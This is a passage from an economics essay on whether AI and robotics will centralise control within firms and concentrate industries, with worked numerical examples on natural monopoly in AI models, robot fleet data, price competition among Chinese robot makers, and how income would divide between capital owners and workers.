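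Communication delays are another obstacle. A signal needs about 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 km away and return through optical fibre. A van travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 cm in that time, but if the connection drops for a second, it moves 14 metres. The van therefore has to be able to brake without instructions from the data centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such delays as a reason to decentralise decisions, and give high-speed trading, military drones and Mars rovers as examples. But the delay only requires the computing to be local. If headquarters wrote the braking software and can replace it overnight, the people near the van have gained no right to make decisions.

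Unforeseen events raise the same issue. Contracts between machines will have gaps, just as contracts between people do, and more machines create more situations to foresee. An AI system on site may therefore need the right to act. But as long as the system follows its controller's instructions, the controller holds that right in practice. The case for leaving decisions to people on site may be clearer in turbulent times, because past data are then a poor guide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to do better in such periods, and concede that the shift to central control may not be smooth.

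Laws and people's preferences can keep decisions local even where central control would be cheaper. Merger rules can limit the size of firms, privacy rules can stop them from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge or therapist. Few people will mind which computer directs a warehouse robot, so the law seems likely to matter far more than preference in warehouses and freight yards.

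AI can also shift knowledge away from headquarters. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, points out that the head office of a franchise chain often has the know-how about marketing and supply, while local staff follow a manual. With capable AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the company with 100 depots, the threshold at full capacity would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think centralisation will still prevail where sites depend heavily on one another.

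Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. Robots cost more than a chatbot account and will probably spread more slowly, but small firms can rent them, as the subscriptions for Chinese driverless vans show. Goldfarb's other example is online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace, where millions of small sellers make their own business decisions and the platform coordinates them. Such a market is partly decentralised, though Amazon sets the terms on which they sell.

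### Would central control work?

Some socialists hope that AI could work out the best use of a whole economy's resources. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calls this a superficial answer to Hayek's argument, and says that concentrated power would be dangerous even if the calculations were right. Better information makes central control more effective, but it doesn't make the people in control benevolent. Lack of information did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and used it to take as much grain as possible.

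Acemoglu also doubts that the calculations would be correct. Hayek wrote that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Acemoglu takes this to mean that even a very powerful language model couldn't handle it. This seems too strong when applied to machines. Hayek's complaint was that statistics lump different things together, but a fleet's records can describe each robot and each parcel separately.

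Acemoglu's argument is stronger when he stresses that an economy has to create information as well as use it. A central system can learn from what people have already done, but somebody has to try a new route or product first. A 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), develops this worry. People who learn something for their own use also add to what everyone knows. If AI agents do the work for them, they learn less, and shared knowledge could shrink until little of use remains. Recent simulations don't settle the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but it fixes the available technology from the start, so neither can discover anything new.

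In the essay, Acemoglu was also concerned about private firms. He warned that Alphabet and Microsoft led the development of AI and were in the business of centralising information, so markets might no longer keep knowledge dispersed. More developers compete today than in 2023, but each of them can still hold an enormous store of data. Acemoglu concluded that keeping the economy decentralised may now require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

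### One centre per firm, or one centre?

Central control within each firm is compatible with competition between many firms. Suppose ten equal firms each run 100 warehouses entirely from headquarters. Each firm has 10% of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is only 1,000, and a customer who dislikes one firm can choose among nine others.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless predict more concentrated industries, but their model isn't enough to establish this. They model a single headquarters and assume that local managers can't deal with each other directly. They justify having a centre partly by counting links. If 100 sites all dealt with one another, they would need 9,900 links, compared with 100 through a headquarters. Hayek's tin users need hardly any of these links, because they only have to watch the price of tin.

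The model also applies the same λ however many sites headquarters joins. With an α of 0.2 and enough capacity, the threshold is 1.204 for 100 warehouses and 1.200 for 1,000. Each of the ten firms already has the whole coordination gain, so merging would not increase it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest treating λ as a lower bound, and if the gain kept growing with every added site, one giant firm would do best in the model. Whether it does is a question about competition between firms.

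AI could even make firms smaller. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to find outside suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to do these jobs at very low cost, which would change what firms choose to make themselves and what they buy. A retailer that needs forty extra vans for one busy week could have its software hire them from six fleets, instead of owning them all year. But AI also reduces the cost of managing a large firm, and nobody yet knows whether that cost will fall faster than the cost of using outside suppliers.

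A government that wanted to plan a whole economy would face a much harder task than any of these firms. With a million sites, an α of 0.2 and the capacity to handle 100 sites, the formula requires a λ of about 12,000. With the capacity to handle 100,000, it still requires a λ of 12. But a government that wants obedience doesn't have to solve Hayek's problem. If ten headquarters already run all the warehouses, officials can leave the planning to them and send orders to ten offices instead of a thousand.

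## Will automated production end up with a few firms?

Whether an automated economy ends up with a few firms or many depends on the advantages large firms have over small ones. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more output, learn from more data, own several stages of production and raise money more cheaply. Cheaper machines, rental and free AI models weaken all four advantages. So far, the pressure towards a few firms looks stronger for software than for the machines themselves.

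### Fixed costs and rented robots

Suppose an automated sorting system costs $20 million a year regardless of volume and saves $0.50 of labour per parcel. It breaks even at 40 million parcels a year ($20 million ÷ $0.50).

| Parcels a year | Labour saved | Net gain | Net gain per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $5 million | −$15 million | −$1.50 |
| 40 million | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| 400 million | $200 million | $180 million | $0.45 |

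The carrier with 400 million parcels can cut its price by up to 45 cents and be no worse off than before it automated. The carrier with 10 million can't match the cut, so it loses customers and falls further below the threshold.

Renting removes that threshold. If a robot company charges the small carrier $0.30 for each parcel its machines sort, the carrier saves $0.20 on every parcel, starting with the first. GreenBox, Symbotic's joint venture with the investor SoftBank, sells automated warehousing as a service, so its customers don't have to buy a system.

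If a robot company spends $20 million a year on a system that several carriers share, and charges them 30 cents a parcel, it needs 67 million parcels a year from all of them together to cover that fixed cost. The large carrier keeps an advantage over the small carrier that pays this fee, because its own system costs it 5 cents a parcel. If several robot companies compete and each serves enough small carriers, the fee could fall close to 5 cents. Renting therefore moves much of the pressure to concentrate from the carriers to their suppliers.

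The delivery trip is another fixed cost. If a van and its driver cost $60 per round, a carrier with 120 parcels on the route pays $0.50 per parcel and a rival with 60 pays $1. If a driverless van cuts the cost of the round to $20, they pay about $0.17 and $0.33. The larger carrier's advantage shrinks from 50 cents per parcel to about 17, so automation can make it easier for a second carrier to serve the same streets.

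### Robots and superstar firms

In *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023) tested whether robots had made American industries more concentrated. They compared 13 industries, mostly in manufacturing, from 2007 to 2018. For each, they measured robots per thousand workers and the share of sales that went to the largest 1% of listed firms.

Comparing robot use and concentration directly could mislead, because a productivity boom at the top firms might raise both. The economists therefore used an instrument, a variable that shifts robot use and should affect concentration only through that shift. Their instrument was the number of robots per thousand workers a year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots sooner. If an industry buys more robots in all these countries, the most likely reason is that robots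 for that industry have improved.

They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in robot density, which is a fifteenfold increase in robots per worker, raises the top firms' share of sales by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 30%. Doubling robots per worker raises it by about 2.6 points (0.038 × ln 2). The effect on the top firms' share of employment was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if robots did much of the extra work.

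The estimate is imprecise. It rests on 117 observations, and its standard error is half its size, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. However, the economists found that robot density did not predict concentration five years earlier, which makes it less likely that robots went to industries that were already concentrating.

They also built a model in which each firm either uses only workers or pays a fixed cost to use robots as well. They fitted it to American manufacturing, where 8.7% of firms used robots and those firms employed 45.1% of the workers. When the price of robots falls by 40% in the model, as it did from 2002 to 2016, the largest 1% of firms raise their share of sales from 26.2% to 27.7%. The increase is about half the 3 percentage points the top four firms actually gained between 1997 and 2012, although the dates and measures don't quite match.

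In the same model, falling robot prices can also reduce concentration. Cheaper robots help the firms that already have them, but they also lead medium-sized firms to automate. The first effect is larger while few firms use robots, so concentration rises, but once robots are cheap enough, the second outweighs it and concentration falls. The rise in concentration that Firooz and colleagues found could therefore be a feature of an early stage of automation, and renting robots could shorten that stage.

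### Is the intelligence layer a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost over $100 million, but each answer it produced cost very little. One model could serve many industries, and the leading companies had already secured scarce data, chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition only among weaker models.

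Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They suggest that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, that ChatGPT cost perhaps $5 billion to run, and that OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue in 2025. One firm could then serve all of ChatGPT's users for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. The market would still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly if each answer costs the same whoever supplies it. But $13 billion of revenue is more than the two firms' combined costs, so the duplicated training cost needn't drive either of them out.

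Imitators also pay less than pioneers. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so it falls to about an eighth in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no free model can yet do, and only for some months.

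The two sides disagree less about user data than they seem to. Vipra and Korinek thought chats with users could improve a model, but called this effect minor as of 2023. Goldstein and Salib think user data has become even less important. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can write these problems without having any users.

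Only a few companies build the best models, but the lead has passed between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read by its o3 model, and in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for o3's more capable successor, GPT-5. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, a commentary that opposes tougher enforcement, likewise finds no lasting market power so far.

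In the last part of the reply, Goldstein and Salib draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that some monopoly profit rewards firms for inventing things, so today's level of concentration may be close to ideal. This is a reason to tolerate concentration for the sake of better products, but it leaves open whether the firms would have too much power.

In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in 2045, together about 6% of the world economy, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%. None of them can overcharge its customers, yet Goldstein and Salib describe such companies as "immensely powerful", and a government would surely hesitate before offending one.

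The argument about costs applies fairly well to robot software, which is also expensive to develop and cheap to copy. It applies less well to the robots themselves, since each one needs its own motors, gears and magnets. The argument about user data is the hardest to apply to robots, because a computer can check an answer in mathematics, but a robot may have to lift a box to find out whether it slips. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again if AI had to learn a trade such as electrical work in real buildings. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives training costs even less weight as a barrier, but thinks that any remaining data advantage comes from deploying a system for particular customers.

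### Raising the money

Fixed costs hurt a small firm more if it also pays more to borrow. Suppose a fleet costs $100 million and lasts five years. A company that borrows at 5% pays about $23 million a year, and one that borrows at 12% pays about $28 million. If the fleet saves $0.50 a parcel, the first company needs 46 million parcels a year to break even and the second needs 55 million. That difference matters, but it's much smaller than the difference in volume between a carrier with 10 million parcels a year and one with 400 million.

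Investors have been willing to back newcomers. In 2017 Google had more money and computing power than any AI start-up, and its researchers had just invented the design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it with outside funding. In robotics, Figure AI raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, though it shipped few humanoids that year.

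However, much of this money comes from large technology companies. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic while also selling it chips and cloud computing, according to Grogan. Such deals add competitors but can leave them dependent on a large, older company. Investors may also lose enthusiasm, which would hurt a robot start-up with few sales more than it would hurt Amazon.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

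Vertical integration creates a different danger. Amazon stores and ships goods for merchants who compete with its own shop. A company that delivered parcels and also supplied routing software to other carriers could profit by making their software slower or less reliable, a practice economists call vertical foreclosure.

Suppose the supplier earns $0.40 on each parcel it delivers and $0.10 in fees on each parcel that another carrier delivers with its software. If it makes the software slightly worse for other carriers and 1 million parcels move to its own vans as a result, it gains $0.30 on each, or $300,000. If carriers with 2 million parcels then leave for a different supplier in protest, it loses $200,000 in fees and is still $100,000 better off. If carriers with 4 million parcels leave, it loses $400,000 and ends up $100,000 worse off than if it had treated everyone equally.

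Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a model of AI companies. In it, the supplier gives rivals worse service than its own product gets whenever:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning rivals' customers. It depends on how much the AI matters to the quality of the final product (α), the supplier's profit margin on that product (m), its market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the loss of fees. It depends on the fee (p), the chance that a rival buys access (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to quality (η) and the quality rivals now get (q). A supplier that earns most of its income from fees, and whose customers can easily leave, has little reason to discriminate.

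The supplier may also treat all customers equally until they have built their operations around its software, and only then let the service deteriorate. It may instead reserve its best model for itself and a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such a restriction. A supplier of driving software that reserved its newest version for its own trucks would have less justification, unless that version was still in testing.

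The model assumes one supplier, so it probably overstates the problem where customers can choose among several. Besanson found no public evidence in April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool over those of its customers. The paper's estimates for individual companies also look unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, it puts the gap in service at 0.27 for Google, but with 20 rivals and the values it states for Google, the gap can't be above about 0.05.

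How easily a customer can leave is the subject of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their model, a company adapts one developer's AI for its own product and later gets the chance to switch to a second developer's model. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to go on adapting that model. But whatever the first developer has published about its model, such as tools and technical details, makes it cheaper to adapt the second one. If both developers then offer the same terms, the company stays when:

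k × Q ≥ η

Here Q is how much the company has used the first model, k is how much the company learns from each unit of use, and η (unrelated to Besanson's η) is how open the first developer has been. Suppose k is 0.02 and η is 0.3. A warehouse operator with 10 units of use has built up an advantage of 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so it switches. With 20 units the advantage is 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so it stays.

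Xu and colleagues find that the first developer's strategy depends on how much customers learn from using its model. If they learn little, it charges a high fee, opens its model fully and lets them leave later. If they learn more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, which lets it publish more. Customers find it easier to leave if their experience also helps with other models, as it would if a warehouse's maps and test routines worked with any supplier's robots.

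Vertical integration can be beneficial in the same model, because if the developer and its customer merge, no fee discourages the customer from using the developer's model. When customers learn a lot from use, the merger raises profits and also benefits consumers. But when they learn little, it can leave both the merged firm and consumers worse off, because the firm has given up the chance to adopt a better rival. No one has yet tested either model with data from robots.

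### Do larger fleets make better robots?

In the data feedback loop, more machines yield more data, which improves the software and sells more machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the first part. It describes training up to 96 AgiBot robots together on tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

The researchers started with π0, Physical Intelligence's open-weight model, and taught it each job with human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised by themselves while people reset the tables and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. After a failure, the software searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on those. The robots continued practising with the updated model.

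Before this practice, the model packed the phone correctly in 95 of 120 tests. After practice with 16 robots it succeeded in 104, and with 96 robots in 118. The tests used two robots that had not taken part, so the skill had transferred to other machines of the same type. With only eight robots, the model became worse than before, perhaps because they produced too few varied successes to learn from.

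A fleet can therefore be too small, but 96 robots are far fewer than Amazon's million, and the 96-robot run took only one working day. Each robot practised for the same time in every fleet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more robots from the effect of having more data. If only the amount of data matters, a firm with 16 robots could catch up in six days. Even a firm with 100,000 robots could hardly improve on 118 out of 120 at this job.

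Larger fleets have a more lasting advantage where rare failures do serious harm. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 attempts and each robot makes 200 attempts a day. A fleet of 100 robots encounters the fault about every five days, and a fleet of ten about every 50. The smaller firm can tolerate the fault if it only causes a dropped phone, but if it causes a van to fail to see a child, a regulator may allow only the firm that finds and fixes it first to operate on the road.

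Other experiments measure how performance grows with the total hours of training data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), the success rate kept rising as researchers increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three makers' robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In unfamiliar scenes, the rate rose from 25.2% with 100 hours to 58.1% with 10,000, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a firm with twice as much data as its rival would be only about 5 points ahead.

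These results are weak evidence about fleets at work, because most such measurements concern training before a robot goes into use, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that varied data often help more than repetition, so a hundred robots in a hundred different shops might improve a model more than a thousand in one warehouse. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls the scaling of robot learning largely an open question, because good data are so scarce.

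### Data from people, other robots and simulators

A company can also collect data without a fleet. The 10,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM* were recordings of people, filmed from their own point of view. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours from people who did everyday tasks with handheld grippers and cameras. In its tests, adding data improved the model's predictions more than enlarging the model did. Xiaomi then added about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from its own robots. A rival would therefore need money and many people to record the data, but it would not need thousands of customers.

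Data from humans or other types of robot are a partial substitute for data recorded on the same type of robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot that learned to clear tables from human data scored 25%, while one that learned from data recorded on the same type of robot scored 65%. Data from a different robot arm also helped, but less than data from the same type of robot.

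Experiments on sharing data between robot types have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) could do tasks on one type of robot that it had seen only on another, and it did them much better than models trained on a single type. Extra data from other types helped a robot with a moderate amount of its own data, but helped less when the robot had plenty. But in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), two-legged robots performed worse when researchers mixed in large amounts of poor-quality data, much of it from four-legged robots. According to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), nobody yet has a principled account of which data help a new robot.

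Better transfer of learning between different kinds of robots could make the market more or less concentrated, depending on who can use the data. Public data would let a newcomer learn from everyone else's machines. If the data are private, a company that runs vans, arms and humanoids can combine what it learns from all of them, which a specialist can't do. Poor transfer would keep the markets separate, so the leader in warehouses would have no head start in kitchens.

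Simulation gives small firms another way to train robots. Some simulators, such as MuJoCo, are free, and they work well for walking but less well for handling soft or cluttered objects. Developers are therefore training "world models", which learn from recordings to predict what will happen when a robot moves. These models also need a lot of data. In *WoW* (2025), the predicted videos became steadily more realistic as the training set grew from 30,000 to 2 million samples, and the last increase brought the largest gains. Vipra and Korinek had already warned that simulation reduces the need for data but requires more computing power. Simulation probably weakens the advantage of firms with large fleets and strengthens that of firms with large data centres.

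Open-weight models lower the cost of a first attempt at automation. Xiaomi has promised to release its model, which learned four difficult new tasks with less than 10 hours of data each on average. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an improved version of π0. Few factories would accept a robot that fails one time in four, but the fleet experiment started with a free model at a similar level and raised its success rate to 98% using 96 robots, a number that a medium-sized firm could afford to rent.

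### Price competition among Chinese robot makers

Chinese makers of humanoid robots have been lowering prices, whereas a few firms with a secure hold on the market could keep them high. Unitree launched its G1 in 2024 at 99,000 yuan, and its smaller R1 in July 2025 at 39,900 yuan. Three months later a start-up called Noetix offered Bumi, a child-sized humanoid, for 9,998 yuan.

These prices are for different machines, and the cheapest ones suit classrooms better than warehouses, so the prices overstate how much cheaper a useful robot has become. The prices still show that an early lead gives a maker little protection. In November 2025 China's state planning agency warned that many of the country's humanoid robots were very similar.

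Price competition can also reduce the number of firms. Makers that sell at a loss eventually run out of money, and the survivors may then raise prices. The combined share of AgiBot and Unitree rose between 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is consistent with this, though local governments may keep some weaker makers in business. Even if prices rose, factories that had bought robots outright during the price war would still have them, but factories that pay monthly for software would be exposed to the increase.

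### Which conditions favour few firms, and which favour many

| | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Each buyer must install a whole system | Buyers can rent by the task |
| Robot prices | Only large firms find robots worthwhile | Medium-sized firms automate too |
| Failures | Rare failures are dangerous | Failures cost a few seconds |
| Data | Each fleet's data stay private | Public data or human recordings are enough |
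| AI models | A lag of six months is costly | Open-weight models do the job |
| Suppliers | They compete with customers who can't leave | They live on fees, and customers can switch |
| Capital | Only established giants can raise it | Investors back newcomers |

These conditions differ between industries, so the answer probably will too. Driverless road transport has several of the features in the middle column. Its rare failures can kill, and regulators and insurers want long safety records, which only large fleets can build quickly. Packing and sorting are closer to the right-hand column, since a robot that drops a parcel can usually try again, and a free model with some local training may be good enough.

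Rented robots and low hardware prices might also let thousands of small warehouses survive, but they might all depend on one company's software unless they can run an open-weight model.

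## Who receives the income when machines do the work?

Thousands of firms could own the robots while most people own none. The split of income between owners and workers depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people. If the owners' share grows, inequality will probably grow too, because a small part of the population holds most company stock. Competition could still pass much of the gain to everyone else through lower prices.

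### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.8% more, σ is 0.8.

Economists often describe production with a formula in which σ stays the same however many machines there are, called a constant-elasticity production function. With K machines and L workers, output is:

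Y = [a × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight a reflects how much of the work suits machines. If each machine and each worker earns what one more of them would add to output, the division of income follows:

capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the capital share starts at 35%, so this ratio is 0.35/0.65, or 0.538. The number of machines per worker then rises tenfold:

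- if σ is 0.8, the ratio becomes 0.538 × 10^(−0.25) = 0.303, and the capital share falls to 0.303/1.303, or about 23%
- if σ is 2, the ratio becomes 0.538 × 10^0.5 = 1.703, and the capital share rises to 1.703/2.703, or about 63%

Machine owners' share of income falls in the first case because the machines still need people. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers are added, the income from each one falls faster than their number grows.

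| σ | Capital share | Output | Wage per worker | Income per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% | × 1.9 | × 2.3 | × 0.13 |
| 1 | 35% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 0.22 |
| 2 | 63% | × 3.1 | × 1.8 | × 0.56 |

Wages rise in all three rows, even where the workers' share of income drops to 37%. But the table only covers the addition of more machines of the same kind. Better robots would also take over new tasks, which would raise a. If a rose from 0.35 to 0.8 along with the tenfold increase in machines, and σ were 2, output would be about 7.5 times as high and wages 16% lower.

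The formula also assumes that everyone who wants a job finds one and that firms compete on price. A firm with few rivals can charge more than its costs and keep the difference. If such profits took 15% of all income, the workers' share would fall from 37% to about 31%.

Most estimates of σ are below 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines are not easy substitutes for labour in the American economy. However, the studies appeared between 1961 and 2017, when nearly all machines needed people to load, run or repair them. Trammell and Patel expect σ to rise above 1 once robots no longer need such help. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht disputes much of their essay but finds this part plausible.

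### Freeman's laws of robo-economics

In an article for IZA World of Labor, Richard Freeman asks readers to imagine a robot that could do their job and earn their current pay. Workers who owned the robot would keep the income and gain free time, but if somebody else owned it, they would have to look for new work, probably at lower pay. The robot is the same in both cases, so Freeman concludes that ownership decides who gains.

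Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, later set out three "laws of robo-economics":

1. Robots become better substitutes for people over time.
2. Technology makes these robots cheaper, which pushes down wages in the work where they compete with people.
3. The effect on incomes depends on who owns the technology.

The first law amounts to a forecast that σ will rise. To support the second law, Freeman cites an estimate that robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about four fifths after adjusting for improved quality. ERF's *What You Gonna Do When the Robot Does the Job Better* has a different third law, which is that robots earn a growing share of income. That version is a prediction about σ and a, while the 2018 version would hold even if the robots' share stayed the same.

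Freeman argues that even if robots are better at everything, firms will still hire people for whatever they do at the lowest relative cost, by the principle of comparative advantage. The principle guarantees that people will have jobs, but not that the jobs will pay well. Suppose a robot rents for $6 an hour and packs 60 boxes in that time, so each box costs 10 cents. A person who packs 30 boxes an hour would have to accept $3 an hour or find work where robots are less productive or more expensive.

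The economist Herbert Simon was more optimistic in 1965. He argued that new technology mostly benefits whichever input is harder to increase. He expected wages to rise because firms can always build more machines, while the number of workers grows slowly. This fits most of the twentieth century well. Freeman replies that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owned the machines. Robots that could fully replace workers would also undermine Simon's premise, because building them would in effect increase the supply of labour.

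The outcome could also lie between Simon's and Freeman's. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) presents a model in which automation raises the return on wealth, so owners' incomes grow while wages can stagnate, and inequality can rise without anyone becoming poorer.

### Who owns the shares now?

The table below gives Trammell and Patel's figures for how publicly traded stock was distributed among American households in 2023. The last column is each group's share of the stock divided by its share of households.

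| Households, by wealth | Share of stock | Average holding, relative to the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

If robots raised yearly dividends by an average of $10,000 per household, a typical holding in the top group would pay $540,000 more, and one in the bottom group would pay $200 more.

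More recent figures from the Federal Reserve are similar. The poorest half of households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of these assets in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Nearly half of that, $13.3 trillion, belonged to the richest 0.1%, according to *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

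The Federal Reserve counts money in workplace pension plans separately, so these figures understate what middle-income households own. But pensions have spread ownership less than people once hoped. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that American workers would own at least half of all company shares through their pension funds by 1985. Freeman reports that the proportion levelled off a little above 35%.

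Rising share prices lifted shares to a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest would lose the most if the market fell, so the current wealth gap could narrow.

These are American figures, but most new factory robots go to China. Where a state-owned company runs the robots, the profits belong to the government, and who benefits depends on how officials use the money.

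### Would inequality compound?

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs interrupt it. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose, so growing inequality corrected itself.

Full automation would remove this correction. The term here means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Workers would then no longer be a bottleneck, adding robots would no longer push up wages, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital.

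Small differences between owners would then compound. Suppose one family saves and invests so that its wealth grows by 8% a year, while another's grows by 3%. If the first family starts with ten times as much as the second, it will have about 107 times as much after 50 years.

Rich families tend to save a larger part of their income. They can also earn higher returns on their savings, because some investments are open only to large investors. Private companies, in which the public can't easily buy shares, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Poorer households have about half of their wealth in property, typically their own homes, which won't produce more when robots improve.

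Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might leave the coefficient at around 0.95, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Under full automation, the coefficient would keep rising if the rich also saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns.

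Trammell and Patel's forecast concerns shares of income, and they accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms. They don't say when full automation will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*, a review of the debate, that their forecast assumes governments will go on protecting private fortunes of any size.

### Competition, land and taxes

Albrecht, an economist, objects that a rising capital share needn't approach 100%. It would do so only if machines could substitute perfectly for people, leaving no task in which people have any advantage, or if adding machines remained worthwhile no matter how many there already were.

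Competition makes the second possibility less likely. An investor who buys a machine has to recover its loss of value and earn enough to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it, and that savers might want another 3%. A $20,000 robot that lost value at the same rate would have to earn $6,600 a year after running costs. While robots are scarce, each might earn $10,000, so investors build more, and the robots compete for work until each earns $6,600. Investors then stop adding robots, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

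This is a good argument against the most extreme forecast, but a capital share of 70% would still be about twice today's. Robots may also need to earn less than in the example. If robots learned to build robots and the price fell to $5,000, each would need to earn only $1,650 a year. Lower returns would slow the growth of every fortune, but a family that reinvests most of its income could still pull ahead of one that has to spend it.

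Land, energy and minerals could also limit the returns on robots. If anyone can build a robot but there are few good sites for a port, competition between robot owners drives up the rent on those sites, and the gains go to landowners. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5% and see little sign of an increase, though they expect it to rise towards 100% if robot factories ever fill the world.

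Landowners may not be a broader group than robot owners. Many ordinary families own a house, but most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. In South Africa, foreigners own about half of the natural resources.

The spiral is a forecast of what happens if governments do little, but they could tax the gains. Trammell and Patel call a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax would discourage investment and so lower wages while workers are still needed. Mowshowitz reports that another economist, Tom Holden, suggests taxing consumption instead.

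### Would people still pay for human work?

As machines make goods cheaper, people may spend more of their money on things they want from other people, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". Imas notes that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

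The main precedent is farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts to people wanting different things as they grew richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

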